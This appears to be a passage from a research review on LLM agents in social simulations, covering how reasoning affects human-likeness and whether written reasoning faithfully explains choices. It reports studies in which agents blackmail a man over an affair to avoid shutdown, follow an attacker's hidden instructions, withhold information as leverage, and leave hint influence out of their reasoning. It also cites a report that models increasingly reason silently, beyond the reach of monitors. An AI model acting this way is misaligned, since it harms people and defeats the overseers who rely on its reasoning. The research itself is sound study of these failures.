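Ge and colleagues also varied whether the prompt asked for no explanation, one sentence or a mathematical justification. Asking for one sentence brought most models closer to the payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical justification often left them further from it than one sentence did. Neither request changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 much, presumably because these models had already reasoned before answering. The experiment didn't control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so some explanations may have come too late to affect it.

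### Forecasting a group's answers

For a wider range of questions, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. They gave each of 45 models a question and a description of a group. Most of the models, including all those in the table below, then stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The score is based on total variation distance:

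*S* = 100 · (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

*P* is the distribution of human answers, *Q* the model's forecast and *U* an equal share for every answer. A perfect forecast scores 100, and equal shares score 0. Suppose that people split 70 to 30 between two answers. A forecast of 80 to 20 scores 50, but a forecast of 95 to 5 scores −25, even though it names the right majority. (The published score averages the denominator over a whole dataset, because it would otherwise be zero when people split evenly.)

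Hu and colleagues tested extra reasoning in two ways, through a prompt and through the models' own settings:

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Step-by-step prompt added | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Step-by-step prompt added | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in reasoning on, up to 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| o4-mini | Effort raised from low to high | 27.77 | 28.99 |

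Two scores rose and two fell, each by less than 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the forecasts too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb, but they didn't test that explanation.

Forecasting a group is also easier than acting as one of its members. A model can conclude that 30% of people would refuse without making the choice itself, but each agent in a simulation has to accept or refuse. Hu and colleagues asked for percentages because these were closer to the human answers than the probabilities with which the same models chose an answer directly. *SimBench* may therefore miss much of the narrowing that occurs when agents reason about their own choices. Its approach could also save compute on simple decisions if the model forecasts the distribution once and the harness draws each agent's action from it.

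Other recent comparisons found similarly small effects. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tested how well models predict users' decisions from long records of their behaviour. Across several sizes of Qwen3, built-in reasoning made little consistent difference and sometimes lowered the score. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated where people first click. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance from the human distribution was 0.30 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 0.32 for GPT-4.1 without it. On closed follow-up questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning was further from people's answers than GPT-4.1.

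*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) predicted people's responses to product ideas from either their own reasons or simulated ones. People's own reasons worked best, and simulated reasons often made the predictions worse. This may be because the model tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, even for respondents who had rejected them. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough, but the model might give those ingredients as a reason to like the product.

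### What training does before any reasoning

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which are trained to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The comparison used Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each model received the record of a session and assigned a probability *p* to the answer the participant gave. The score is the average of −ln *p*, and a lower score means the model predicted the answers better.

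Overconfident predictions score much worse on this measure. If people split 70 to 30, a model that predicts 70 to 30 averages 0.61, one that predicts 50 to 50 averages 0.69, and one that predicts 99 to 1 averages 1.39.

Models with reasoning training fit the human answers worse than their base models did, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was small but appeared in almost every comparison. Overconfidence can't fully explain it, because the further-trained models were also less accurate at predicting which option a person would choose. In the Qwen family, the drop in fit from instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5.

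None of the models wrote any reasoning in this test, so the result reflects their training, not the reasoning text. Ordinary instruction training also produced a loss of 0.11 standard deviations, so training a model to reason accounts for little of the difference. Switching reasoning off leaves the effects of training in place, so it does not restore the base model.

Telling a model about the individual didn't help either. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and questionnaire answers to the prompt, the fit changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This is consistent with the result for the agent that played a seven-year-old, where the role changed the agent's final number but not its arithmetic.

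### A game in which reasoning brought models closer

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). Players see four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked at random in each round, and then have to name the biased one.

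All four buttons start with a probability of 25%. One red result raises the pressed button's probability to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to 6.25%. The best strategy is always to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, while the 46 people who completed all 100 of their games succeeded in about 61%.

Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into the part caused by pressing uninformative buttons and the part caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. For eight models run with both less and more reasoning, extra reasoning cut the shortfall from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the shortfall from uninformative presses by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a model of memory and choice to every player. With more reasoning, the agents weighted early and late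 evidence more evenly, followed the evidence more consistently and repeated their last press less often. All three changes brought their fitted values closer to those of humans.

The success rate of models with extended built-in reasoning rose by 40 points between the shortest and longest games. It rose by about 11 points for models that wrote up to 500 tokens of visible reasoning, and by about 3 points for models that answered with a single token. These groups contain different models, so the gaps can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

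Even with extended reasoning, the resemblance to people was only partial:

| Player | Lost through poor sampling | Lost through wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People gathered evidence well but used it less well, and the models did the reverse. Their overall success rates were almost equal, so comparing only those rates would make the models look very human. A simulation of shoppers, for example, would misrepresent how they search for information.

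### Where the agents start and where people stand

These findings are easier to reconcile if reasoning generally moves agents towards the calculated best answer. Whether that makes them more like people depends on where the agents start and how far people are from that answer. In the button game, people play almost optimally and models with little reasoning play much worse, so models become more like people as they play better. In the gambles that Ge and colleagues chose, people's choices are far from the calculated answer, and agents that approach it move away from those choices.

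Reasoning can also make agents overshoot human behavior. In the two-thirds game, the step-by-step prompt moved the average guess of the Qwen2-72B agents from 13.6 points above the human average to 17.9 points below it. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, 15 reasoning steps brought GPT-4o's cooperation close to the human level, but that match could easily be an accident, because nothing in the reasoning about self-interest would have kept cooperation from falling further.

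Fan and colleagues' lottery result doesn't fit this account, because the step-by-step prompt moved the agents away from the calculated answer. Researchers therefore can't rely on the account to predict which way the prompt will shift choices in a new game.

The studies also tested different things under the name of reasoning and judged the results by different standards:

| Study | What the model produced | What differed | Measure | Effect |
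|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A forecast for a group | Prompt or reasoning setting | Total variation distance | Between −1.4 and +1.2 points |
| Binz and colleagues | A probability for each person's answer | Training only | Average of −ln *p* | Slightly less human-like |
| Ge and colleagues | Its own choice between gambles | Mostly the model | Correlation across versions | Mostly less human-like |
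| Guiomar and colleagues | Its own moves in a game | Amount of reasoning | Losses and fitted parameters | Closer in drawing conclusions, less so in sampling |

Correlation ignores a constant gap between agents and people, so agents that chose the risky option 30 percentage points more often than people in every version would still score a perfect 1. Fitted parameters depend on the formula being fitted. When shown stated odds, the people in Ge and colleagues' experiment looked extremely averse to risk under one form of prospect theory but only mildly averse under another.

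Results for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on records of psychology experiments, differ widely between measures. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people's answers better than its base model, even in experiments it hadn't trained on. On *SimBench*, it also beat its base model but scored only 8.54, well below the ordinary instruction-trained version's 16.56. In the button game, Centaur models performed close to chance level, far from people's results.

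People may also choose differently when they have time to think, as disputed experiments on cooperation under time pressure suggest. Researchers should therefore compare agents that reason at length with people who had time to do the same.

### A negotiation that almost never ends in agreement

All these tests score separate decisions or a player working alone. In a simulation, agents respond to one another, and small peculiarities in each reply can add up over many turns. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, studied this by having five agents negotiate a regulation for 15 turns, and tested whether they played like humans rather than how well they played.

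Two of the three scenarios concern limits on trading by banks, and the third concerns whose electricity is cut first in a shortage. One agent acts per turn. It sees its private goals and the last five turns, then supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-proposal or leaves. The prompt includes a warning that an authority will decide any issue left open after the last turn.

A fixed rule uses the last ten turns to classify how each run ended. The run counts as a compromise if at least 30% of those turns are concessions and at least two agents made them. It counts as a consensus if at least 80% of them are support or concessions and the final round contains nothing else. In every other run, the authority decided.

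Andric ran each scenario 15 times with each combination of model and condition. These are the runs that ended in agreement:

| Model | No notebook | Built-in reasoning, no notebook | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | – | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Total | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

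Without a notebook, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement, and built-in reasoning did not change this. Even the plain condition included a little reasoning, because its prompt asked for a short interpretation of the situation before the action. In the notebook condition, each agent kept private notes under five headings: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, its view of its opponents and the open issues. It rewrote these notes every turn before choosing an action.

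Reasoning changed the course of some negotiations. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek with reasoning looked far more lifelike, especially in the electricity scenario, where its agents used a wide mix of actions, softened their position in 93% of runs and never followed the same sequence twice. Yet all 15 of those runs ended without agreement, and in each one some party was still rejecting a core demand in the final turns, a pattern that a check for variety alone would have missed.

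Andric then tested other explanations for the notebook's success, mostly with Gemini:

| Possible explanation | Test | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| More room to write | No notebook, but the same limit of 1,024 tokens per turn | 0 of 90 |
| Any private notes would do | Notebooks with headings unrelated to bargaining | 0 of 60 |
| Private thinking is enough | Free-form private thinking, same token limit | 0 of 15 |
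| The information is enough | A ready-made summary of who had softened and the turns left | 0 of 15 |
| The word "concessions" prompts concessions | Notebook without that vocabulary | 10 of 10 |
| More randomness would do | Temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, no notebook | 0 of 60 |

The free-form test is the closest to a step-by-step prompt. It made the agents slightly more varied, and they softened in 7 of 15 runs, but they never reached agreement. Raising the temperature didn't help either, much as random token choice did little to vary behaviour in Yu and colleagues' virtual town. Agents reached agreement only when they wrote their own notes on the state of the bargaining. Andric suggests that the notes made progress visible, but the experiment doesn't establish how the notes worked.

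The result for built-in reasoning has two small qualifications. When Andric raised DeepSeek's token limit from 768 to 1,024, two of 45 runs reached agreement. At Gemini's highest effort level, more than 40% of turns were unusable, many because the reply broke the required format. The harness recorded unusable turns as opposition, so Andric excluded those runs from conclusions about behaviour.

### Whether deadlock is unrealistic

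Holding out might simply be sensible, since the authority settles everything at no cost to the agents. To test whether the rules prevented agreement, Andric replaced the language models with scripted negotiators in one of the banking scenarios. One script becomes more likely to concede as time runs out. Its probability of conceding on turn *t* of 15 is

(*t*/15)<sup>*β*</sup>

where *β* varies between agents from 0.5 to 3. On turn 12, an agent with *β* = 1 concedes with probability 0.8, and one with *β* = 3 with probability 0.51.

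| Scripted strategy | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Concedes more as time runs out | 14 of 15 |
| The same, with 10% random actions | 13 of 15 |
| A mixture of strategies | 13 of 15 |
| Supports a deal once others have softened enough | 7 of 15 |
| Concedes only after someone else has | 0 of 15 |
| Never concedes | 0 of 15 |

The rules clearly permit agreement, but the scripts are not people. The fifth row also weakens the case that deadlock is unrealistic, because people do negotiate by waiting for the other side to move first. The stronger argument that it is unrealistic is that all 135 runs ended in deadlock. That result would be very unlikely if a simulation's true rate of non-agreement were below 97%, and Andric knows of no recorded setting in which people fail to agree so consistently.

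Andric had no data from people who played the same negotiation. The nearest real procedure, in which American agencies negotiate a rule with the affected parties, reaches full consensus in about a third of cases. Both conditions look wrong against that rough benchmark, since agents in one almost never agreed and agents in the other agreed 78% of the time. Andric accepts that the notebook version isn't realistic either and presents it only as proof that agreement was possible. Fifteen runs with five people each would take 75 participants per scenario and give a first estimate of how often the agents should fail to agree.

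## Whether the written reasoning explains the choice

Andric's negotiators began to reach agreements once they kept notes, and GPT-4o mostly stopped contributing to the public good once it wrote out its reasoning. In both experiments the agents wrote reasons for their choices. Those reasons may not explain the choices, because a step-by-step prompt can change an action in at least four ways, and the written reasons matter in only one of them. Researchers still often treat such text as an explanation.

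### Four ways to change an action

| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Computation: the model runs once for every token it writes, whatever the token says | Replace the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens |
| Content: what the reasoning says makes one action more likely | Keep prompt and length the same, and give agents reasoning about different things |
| Suggestion: the instruction implies that the researcher wants an analytical answer | Keep the instruction, but make the agent act before it can reason |
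| Format: a longer or more structured reply changes the choice, or the harness misreads it | Use one reply format for all agents, swap the option labels, and check a sample of replies by hand |

Replacing reasoning with meaningless filler isolates the effect of computation only if the filler is as long as the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of this test that replaces all the reasoning with a single "...". This removes both length and content, so a changed answer shows that the reasoning mattered but not whether its length or its content was responsible. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes a finer test, which replaced increasing shares of the reasoning with placeholder Latin in steps of 5%. The more text the researchers replaced, the more often the two models changed their answers, whereas rewording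 the reasoning made almost no difference. Both results are evidence that content matters, as is Andric's finding that notes under headings unrelated to bargaining never led to agreement.

The content test suggested earlier for the public goods game compares reasoning about the agent's own earnings with reasoning about the group's. A researcher can make it stricter by pasting texts of equal length, written beforehand by GPT-4o, into an otherwise unchanged prompt. Each text has to stop before it names an action, or the agent may just follow the conclusion. Nearly all of Liu and colleagues' forward-looking training examples ended in cooperation, so they had this problem.

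Testing for suggestion is easiest with an open-weight model, because the harness can write the first words of the reply itself. After a step-by-step prompt it might write "My choice is Option" and let the model supply only the letter. The agent has then read the request for analysis but had no chance to carry it out. The harness can also do the reverse and place reasoning from a step-by-step run after a direct prompt. With the two ordinary conditions, this gives four cooperation rates (the figures are invented):

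| Wording of the prompt | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 55% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 50% |

An ordinary comparison would show only that cooperation falls from 90% to 50%. The full table shows that the wording alone lowers cooperation by 10 points without reasoning and by 5 with it, and that the reasoning accounts for the other 30 to 35. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same distinction as two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it.

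The format of replies can produce a large measured effect even when agents' decisions don't change. Suppose 95% of agents cooperate under both prompts, but the harness records the wrong option for 10% of the long replies. The measured cooperation rate under the step-by-step prompt is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and the researcher reports a false 9-point drop.

### Cutting and editing the text

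Most of the standard tests of whether reasoning affects an answer go back to a 2023 paper by Lanham and others. In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the reasoning off at some point and sees what the model answers. *LIFT* (2025) scores the part from step *i* onwards as

ln P(*a* | *x*, *r*) − ln P(*a* | *x*, *r*<sub>1</sub> … *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* the full reasoning and *a* the answer. If an agent defects with probability 0.9 after all its reasoning and 0.3 after only the first two steps, everything from the third step onwards scores ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A score near 0 means that the earlier steps, or the prompt itself, had already settled the choice.

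Researchers can also cut the reasoning off partway, let the agent continue from there, and check whether it makes the same choice. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested this on agents that had come across an attacker's instructions hidden in their working material, in situations where the same agent sometimes followed the instructions and sometimes didn't. New continuations from the first 30% of the reasoning matched the original outcome in 73% of cases, and continuations from the first 70% matched it in 84%. If an agent follows the instructions half the time, two unrelated runs match 50% of the time. Every run from a given situation had the same prompt, and the model carries only the prompt and the partial reasoning into the continuation, so the reasoning text must have influenced the action.

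The decision formed unevenly over the course of the reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the text written by the 30% mark determined 0.30 of the variation in outcomes. This rose only to 0.32 by the halfway point, then to 0.66 by the 70% mark. A researcher who reads only the opening of an agent's reasoning can therefore miss the part that determines the action.

If cutting the text makes no difference to the answer, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have worked out the rest without writing it down. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the final part of their reasoning, but did not establish whether they were remembering the answer or computing it silently. Models have since become much better at silent computation. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*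 (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. A model prompted to answer directly may therefore still reason before it chooses.

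An editing test changes a written reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes to match. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that required following two to six of these facts in a row. The model wrote down the name it reached at each step. The researchers then changed one of those names and let the model continue. With Qwen3-4B, the final answer switched to the one implied by the altered name in 88.2% of cases.

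The researchers compared editing the text with activation patching, a more direct intervention that leaves the text unchanged. They ran the model on a version of the problem in which the step led to a different name, recorded the model's internal state at that name, and copied it into the original run. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the same state to a random position. On the same items, editing the text switched the answer more often than patching, by 11.4 percentage points. The gap was widest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points.

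Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing tests overstate how much a model relies on its written steps. A model reads the edited step and may follow it even if it would otherwise have reached the answer another way. Their smaller model relied on its steps much less as questions got harder, and its patching rate fell from 68.4% for questions with two facts to 29.7% for those with six. These are lookup questions with one right answer, so the percentages are weak evidence about a prisoner's dilemma, where an edit can also fail because the model argues against it.

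### A stated reason that barely matters

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested decisions instead of puzzles. In their main scenario, an agent can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. From each of four models with built-in reasoning, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, and generated 100 new continuations at every sentence.

Some agents wrote sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". To test whether these sentences affected the agents' choices, the researchers had to remove the idea completely, because a model often restates a deleted sentence a few lines later. They regenerated the text until nothing similar appeared, which took one to four attempts for sentences about survival.

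The researchers then compared the outcomes with and without the idea, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For sentences about survival, it was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as sending the man an email about the affair, had a larger effect. This suggests that the plan led to the action and that the agents' stated motive was mostly a justification.

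GPT-4o's resolution to "ensure self-interest" in Li and Shirado's public goods game needs the same test. It looks like the cause of the defection that follows, but the sentences about survival also looked like a cause. A researcher could regenerate that step until self-interest no longer appears anywhere in the reasoning, and count how often the agent contributes. If the agent still rarely contributes, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the comparison of payoffs a few steps earlier.

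Macar and colleagues also found that the usual way of editing reasoning can understate its influence on decisions. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences that the model had generated at that point in the text had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The handwritten and borrowed sentences often fitted the text badly, and the reasoning that followed didn't build on them or soon overrode them. An edit may therefore have no effect only because the later reasoning didn't incorporate it, whereas in the lookup questions the model followed edits too readily.

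These methods require access to the raw reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it. All these experiments used models with openly available weights. With a hosted model that hides its reasoning or returns only a summary, a researcher can edit the visible text but not the hidden text before it.

### A cue that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can also omit something that influenced the choice. Researchers usually demonstrate this by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model follows the cue without mentioning it in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached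 the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

They pasted the opening of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing it. So the hint worked partly through the written reasoning, by influencing which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The models wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

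Every simulation prompt contains possible cues of this kind, including an agent's name, its role and the order of the options. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant whose CV stayed the same while the name varied by gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning about applicants, but the name still affected which considerations came up. An agent might write that a candidate is overqualified, and that sentence might lower the chance of an interview. A researcher who examined only the sentence's effect on the decision would miss that the name had made the sentence more likely.

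### Counting reasons in agents' private thoughts

Simulation studies rarely run such tests and more often sort what agents write into types. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a simulated company of ten agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Perfect play completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, but groups of o3 agents averaged 34.

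The researchers searched 8,807 "private thoughts" for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They also ran a version in which the harness sent every useful request automatically, so that the agents only had to share information and submit finished tasks.

| Model | Thoughts about withholding or leverage | Tasks completed with automatic requests, as a share of perfect play |
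|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.3% | 30.1% |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 99.1% |

For o3 the text and the behaviour fit together. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the failures of such models were deliberate. But o3-mini completed hardly more tasks than o3 and answered only about 77% of requests, and it almost never wrote about withholding anything. Anyone who relied on the thoughts would have found o3's reluctance to share and missed o3-mini's. (Withholding isn't the whole story for either model. With automatic requests, o3 agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had everything they needed, and o3-mini agents 61%.)

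Yadav and colleagues describe the agents' written thoughts as reasoning produced before selecting actions, but the reply template in their prompt puts the list of actions first and the thoughts last. Most of these models have built-in reasoning, so the thoughts may summarise hidden reasoning from before the choice, but they may equally be justifications written afterwards.

The thoughts could still have influenced later rounds, because the harness showed each agent its own earlier thoughts. In one variation, the researchers hid these thoughts, along with the other agents' revenues and the public system messages. The o3 groups then completed 42.0 tasks instead of 34.4, with a margin of error of 12.6, so the result does not clearly show that seeing earlier thoughts had reduced the number of tasks o3 completed.

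The thoughts are still useful as a source of ideas to test. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders keep a copy, so this agent seems to have misunderstood the rules, perhaps because the instructions tell agents to "transfer" information. A researcher could test this by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that senders keep everything they send. If o3 then shared freely, its apparent bargaining would have been largely a mistake about the rules. Yadav and colleagues tested a different idea by paying agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared. This raised o3's output from 34.4 tasks to 100.0. This experiment changed the rules and did not rely on the thoughts, so it is much better evidence about what held o3 back than any count of phrases.

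### More backward induction when the end is known

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, classified reasoning in a repeated game about war. In each period, two agents choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being the only one attacked. Four models played 80 games of the basic version and 80 of each of three variations. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but only agents in the "known end" version were told this.

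| Version | Games ending in war | Type of reasoning that became more common | Share of reasoning entries, basic version → variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | – | – |
| Three agents | 81.3% | Attacking first as a precaution | 27.9% → 34.4% |
| Known end | 100% | Backward induction | 1.2% → 27.3% |
| Public messages | 42.5% | Trust and signalling | 5.1% → 14.0% |

Backward induction is the argument from a known last round, described earlier for repeated dilemmas. Chupilkin assigned the versions, so the experiment establishes that knowing the end caused both more attacks and more of this reasoning. The increase in the reasoning, from 1.2% to 27.3%, may explain why every game with a known end finished in war, but the change to the prompt could also have caused the reasoning and the attacks separately. Some increase was almost certain whatever the agents did, because an agent that hasn't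 been told of a last period can hardly reason back from it.

Chupilkin's basic prompt asks for an action, a message and the reasoning, in that order. From the second period onwards, agents could see their own earlier reasoning, but 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first period. In those games, visible reasoning could not have influenced the attack unless a model departed from the requested order. Chupilkin also cautions that the logs are generated explanations, not transparent windows into cognition.

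The shares also depend on how long the games lasted. In the basic version, a game with an attack in the first period produces two entries, one per agent, while a peaceful game produces twenty. The published attack times imply that the 28 peaceful games supplied about 560 of roughly 666 entries, or 84%. In half of all entries, agents argued for cooperation because the end was unknown, but this share mostly reflects the agents that cooperated for ten periods. Counting only each agent's first entry would remove this distortion.

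A researcher could test the backward induction argument with the method used for the professor's hint. The harness would have agents reason before acting in games with a known end, cut the text before it names an action, and paste it into games whose prompt doesn't mention the end. But the pasted text would mention ten periods and so reveal the end. A fairer test would tell agents the end in every game and regenerate their reasoning until it no longer contained backward induction. If the agents attacked just as often, the argument was not needed to produce the attacks.

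### Whether people have the same reasons

Even when reasoning drives an agent's choice, it may not resemble the reasoning of the people the agent represents. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a simulation has matched their reasons, because different reasons often lead to the same action. For example, one pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone with her household, while another ignores it because she distrusts the caller. A simulation can produce the right number of missed calls but the wrong reasons for them.

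The mistake matters when someone uses the simulation to choose a remedy. Suppose that 60 of 100 women miss the call, 40 because they share a phone and 20 out of distrust, and that the simulation also has 60 missed calls, but 20 from shared phones and 40 from distrust. If a more trusted voice won over half of the distrustful women, it would reach 10 more women in reality and 20 more in the simulation.

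Kim and Boggust propose judging an agent's reasoning by its representational adequacy, meaning whether it matches what members of the simulated population would say in that situation. Faithfulness instead means that the reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer. An agent could faithfully report a calculation of expected payoffs that no human player would think about, or write a very human complaint about unfairness that had no effect on its choice. Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure adequacy. People's own accounts are an imperfect benchmark, since people have only partial access to their reasons and may give the ones that sound best.

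In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, 94 Indian women rated three sunscreens from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to buy them, and explained each rating. Language models coded the explanations into seven reasons, such as price or trust in the evidence, and marked each as a point in favour, an objection or absent. A regression that predicted the ratings from only the women's backgrounds and the product descriptions had an average error of 0.863 points. Adding the reasons lowered the error to 0.625.

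The researchers then replaced the women's reasons with ones that a model had predicted from the background and product description alone. They tested this on 30 difficult cases:

| Reasons given to the regression | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Those from a random other case | 1.853 |
| Simulated by a model | 2.276 |

The regression did worse with the simulated reasons than with no reasons. The model listed about 63% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of its reasons matched theirs, so it listed roughly three times as many as they did. Its reasons were often the product's selling points, so the regression used a long list of arguments for buying a sunscreen that the woman may have disliked.

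The top row has an unfair advantage because the women explained their ratings after giving them. Someone who had just chosen 2 would naturally write down objections, and those objections reveal the rating. The comparison between the other three rows doesn't have this problem, but it rests on 30 cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty. This comparison shows that a fluent list of reasons can mislead, but not how often that happens with ordinary cases or in other kinds of simulation.

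Researchers can also test a stated reason without editing the text, by changing the rules so that different reasons lead to different actions. A responder who refuses 10 tokens out of 100 in the ultimatum game may want to punish the proposer, or may dislike getting less than the other player. If a random draw sets the split, responders who wanted to punish should now accept, because the proposer didn't choose the split, while those who dislike getting less should still refuse. This test also works with human players, and with models whose reasoning the researcher can't read or edit.
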